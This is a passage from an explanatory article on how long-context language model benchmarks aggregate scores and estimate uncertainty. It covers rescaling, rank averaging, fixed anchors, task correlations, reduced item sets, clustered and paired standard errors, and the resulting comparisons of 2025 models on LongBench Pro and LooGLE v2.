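| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 24.7 | 23.8 |
| Summaries, claim-based F1 | 38.8 | 53.5 |
| Average with ROUGE-L | 52.2 | 49.9 |
| Average with claim-based F1 | 56.9 | 59.8 |

Changing the summary metric changes which model has the higher average, even though each model's summaries stay the same. ROUGE-L gives fluent summaries nearly the same score, so the ranking in the first average, which uses ROUGE-L, depends mainly on the question-answering scores.

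The same thing happens on real leaderboards. *LongLeader* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combined existing datasets into one leaderboard, averaging within each type of task and then across types so that a type with many datasets would not dominate. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, six models scored from 10.5 to 99.2 on synthetic retrieval, but only from 23.4 to 29.8 on summaries. Going from the worst score to the best adds 17.7 points to the overall average for retrieval and 1.3 for summaries.

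Mixtral had the highest average on these texts, 44.69, just ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet with 44.23. Claude led by 9 to 19 points on three of the five task types, but Mixtral led by 53.1 to 12.3 on learning a task from examples in the prompt. Without that type, Claude would lead by 52.2 to 42.6. One dataset of that type consists of trivia questions, on which Claude had a token F1 of 33.6 and the much weaker Llama 2 7B had 83.7. Claude probably knew the answers but lost points for giving them in full sentences, because token F1 penalizes extra words.

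Chen and colleagues note that the reliability of the available datasets is unclear. They looked for datasets that reflect real uses, separate models at different lengths, and are neither too hard nor too easy. These criteria are sensible but don't measure how stable a dataset's scores are. For example, the multiple-choice set for texts above 32,000 tokens has only 63 questions, so the gap between Claude 3 Sonnet's 74.6% and Claude 2.1's 71.4% is two questions (47 correct answers versus 45). In the leaderboard for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, a score on these 63 questions has the same weight as a score on 4,200 questions about shorter texts.

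### Rescaling to the best and worst model

In the LooGLE preprint, Li and colleagues rescaled the scores on each task for one of their charts, so that the worst model got 40 and the best got 100:

rescaled score = 40 + 60 × (score − worst) / (best − worst)

This gives every task the same range, but each model's score then depends on which other models are tested. The table applies the formula to the preprint's two short-dependency tasks, first with the four strongest systems and then with LLaMA2-7B-32K added.

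| System | Short questions, judge model | Cloze, partial match | Rescaled average, four systems | Rescaled average, five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 32,000-token window | 71.52 | 80.81 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4, 8,000-token window | 53.99 | 76.62 | 62.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.82 | 63.42 | 62.0 | 91.4 |
| LlamaIndex | 59.61 | 66.86 | 55.6 | 89.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B-32K | 3.18 | 0.58 | – | 40 |

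Adding one very weak model raises LlamaIndex by 34 points and puts GPT-3.5 ahead of the smaller-window GPT-4. None of their answers changed.

The ACL version of *LooGLE* drops the rescaling and gives the four systems overall scores of 51, 41, 40 and 40, in the order of the table. Plain averages of its seven task scores are about 52, 45, 44 and 40, so the published figures seem to come from another calculation.

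### Task scores, ranks and fixed anchors

Reporting each task separately loses the least information. At 128,000 tokens, the August version of GPT-4o has a HELMET average of 64.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro has 64.4, but Gemini leads in four of the seven categories. Without synthetic recall, Gemini also leads on average, 60.0 to 58.9. Someone who needs summaries can see from the category scores that Gemini leads in summarization, 46.4 to 43.2.

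Average ranks avoid the problem of different units, but they treat a lead of 0.1 points like a lead of 20. They also depend on which models are included. Across LongLeader's five task types, Mixtral has an average rank of 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet 2.2. If we remove a third model, Mistral, the other two tie at 1.8.

Fixed anchors avoid this dependence. Before the test, the tester chooses a floor *f* and a ceiling *c* for each task and then calculates

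anchored score = 100 × (score − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For a four-option test, the floor could be 25, the score from guessing. For ROUGE-L, the floor could be the score of a summary written from the title alone, and the ceiling could be the score one expert's summary gets when compared with another's. With a floor of 19 and a ceiling of 35, a ROUGE-L of 25 becomes 37.5 out of 100, and adding models later doesn't change that. The choice of floor and ceiling still affects how much each task counts in the combined score. In this example, one point of ROUGE-L becomes 6.25 points on the new scale, which magnifies chance differences as well as real ones.

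The safest choice is to publish each task's score and, if a single number is needed, add an anchored average with weights chosen for a stated use.

### What correlations between tasks imply

An overall score is easiest to interpret when the tasks rank models similarly. Yen and colleagues measured this similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tasks rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Across 35 instruction-tuned models at 128,000 tokens, no synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. Scores on short questions about retrieved passages predicted scores on the other realistic tasks better than synthetic tasks did, so Yen and colleagues recommend these questions for quick checks during development.

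The realistic categories also differed from one another. Scores for answering with citations and for learning from many examples correlated poorly with the rest. The category scores listed for 22 models in the main results give a correlation of 0.73 between long-document questions and summaries, and −0.26 between summaries and learning from many examples.

When scores on two kinds of task are negatively correlated, the overall ranking depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes. HELMET's average therefore summarizes seven chosen categories rather than measuring one long-text ability. Formatting problems and chance can also lower correlations, so a low correlation doesn't prove that two tasks need different abilities.

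### How few items preserve a ranking

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) reduced LongBench from nearly 5,000 items to 237 in *MiniLongBench*. They grouped items by how 20 models scored on them and kept one item from each group. Across more than 60 models, scores on the small set had a rank correlation of 0.95 with scores on the full benchmark. This rose to 0.97 when they used the 237 results to estimate each model's full score. Running the small set takes about 4.5% as much computation.

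This makes the small set useful for frequent checks during development, but a correlation of 0.97 among 60 models still allows a typical shift of about four places in the ranking. The models also range from the old OPT-30B to DeepSeek-V3, and such large differences are easy to rank. By contrast, Qwen2.5-32B and ChatGLM4-9B differ by no more than 0.01 in any of the six categories on the small set, and their averages are equal. Some tasks have only four or six items left, too few for a useful score of their own.

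Huang and colleagues also tested random subsets to show that LongBench has many redundant items. They drew 10,000 subsets but analysed only the 7,500 that agreed best with the full benchmark, which makes random selection look more reliable than it is.

### Questions about the same document

The standard error of a score is the typical difference between that score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly,

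SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With 70% accuracy on LooGLE's 1,951 short-dependency questions, the standard error is 1.0 percentage points, assuming the questions are independent. But those questions come from only 105 articles. If the model memorized an article during training, it may do better on many of that article's questions, and if the tester cuts out the middle of an article, it may do worse on many of them. Another question about the same article therefore adds less information than a question about a new one.

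Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* deals with this by adding a term for questions that belong together. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula,

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions about the same document, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum covers all such pairs in both orders. If every document has *m* questions and their scores have a correlation of ρ, this is approximately

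SE(clustered) = SE × √[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

LooGLE has an average of 18.6 short questions per article. If we assume that scores on questions about the same article have a correlation ρ of 0.1, the standard error is 1.04 × √(1 + 17.6 × 0.1), or 1.7 points. The 95% margin grows from about ±2.0 to ±3.4 points, and the 1,951 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones. The standard error would be 1.4 points if ρ were 0.05 and 2.6 points if it were 0.3. A tester can estimate ρ from the individual scores.

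Another method is to draw whole articles at random with replacement, recalculate the score each time, and see how much it varies. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does this. It also draws repeated answers to the same question as a group, because three runs of 1,500 questions are not 4,500 independent observations.

Ignoring these groups makes the standard error in the LooGLE example 40% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. Adding questions reduces this kind of uncertainty but does not remove a judge model's systematic errors.

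### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually find many of the same questions hard. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each question, *d*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ(A) − *s*ᵢ(B), and then the standard error of the average difference:

SE(difference) = standard deviation of *d*ᵢ / √*n*

Suppose A gets 70% of the 1,951 questions right and B gets 67%. A alone is right on 12% of the questions, and B alone on 9%. The paired standard error is 1.0 points, compared with 1.5 if we treat the two scores as unrelated, so A's 3-point lead is about three standard errors instead of two. The differences can also cluster by article, so the tester should apply the clustered formula to *d*ᵢ. With a within-article correlation of 0.05, the paired standard error would rise to 1.4 points.

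Comparing many models also produces false positives. The 46 models tested on LongBench Pro form 1,035 pairs. Even if all the models were equally good, about 52 pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level. *evalci* includes corrections for this, such as Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons.

### Where the leading models stand

The scores in the table below are for models from 2025. Stronger models have since replaced them, so the table doesn't show what the best models could do in December 2026.

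| Benchmark | Higher score | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.42 | GPT-5, 72.61 | 0.81 |
| LongBench Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.42 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 69.87 | 3.55 |
| LooGLE v2 | GPT-4.1, 59.20 | o3-mini, 43.23 | 15.97 |
| LooGLE v2 | o3-mini, 43.23 | DeepSeek-R1, 41.85 | 1.38 |

If we treat the questions as independent and the two models' scores as unrelated, each gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points. For LongBench Pro this is an upper estimate, because partial credit and averaging over three runs reduce the variation. A gap of about 3.2 points would then be significant.

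Gemini's lead over GPT-5 on LongBench Pro is well below that. A paired comparison could make it significant only if the two models scored nearly the same on almost every item. Their order also depends on the language. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 leads 73.24 to 72.35 in English and Gemini leads 74.49 to 71.97 in Chinese. Gemini's lead over Claude is probably real.

On LooGLE v2, GPT-4.1's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are too close to rank. The gap between those two also depends on how the scores are averaged. The overall scores that He and colleagues publish match an average over questions, which gives the task of tracing function calls nearly four times the weight of the task of calculating a financial measure. Weighting the ten tasks equally would widen the gap from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The clustering of questions by document adds some uncertainty,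 especially in law, where the percentages imply 453 questions about only 33 court cases.

LongBench v2 has only 503 questions, so its scores are less precise. In April 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Bai and colleagues' leaderboard with 63.3%. That score has a standard error of at least 2.1 points, or a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points.
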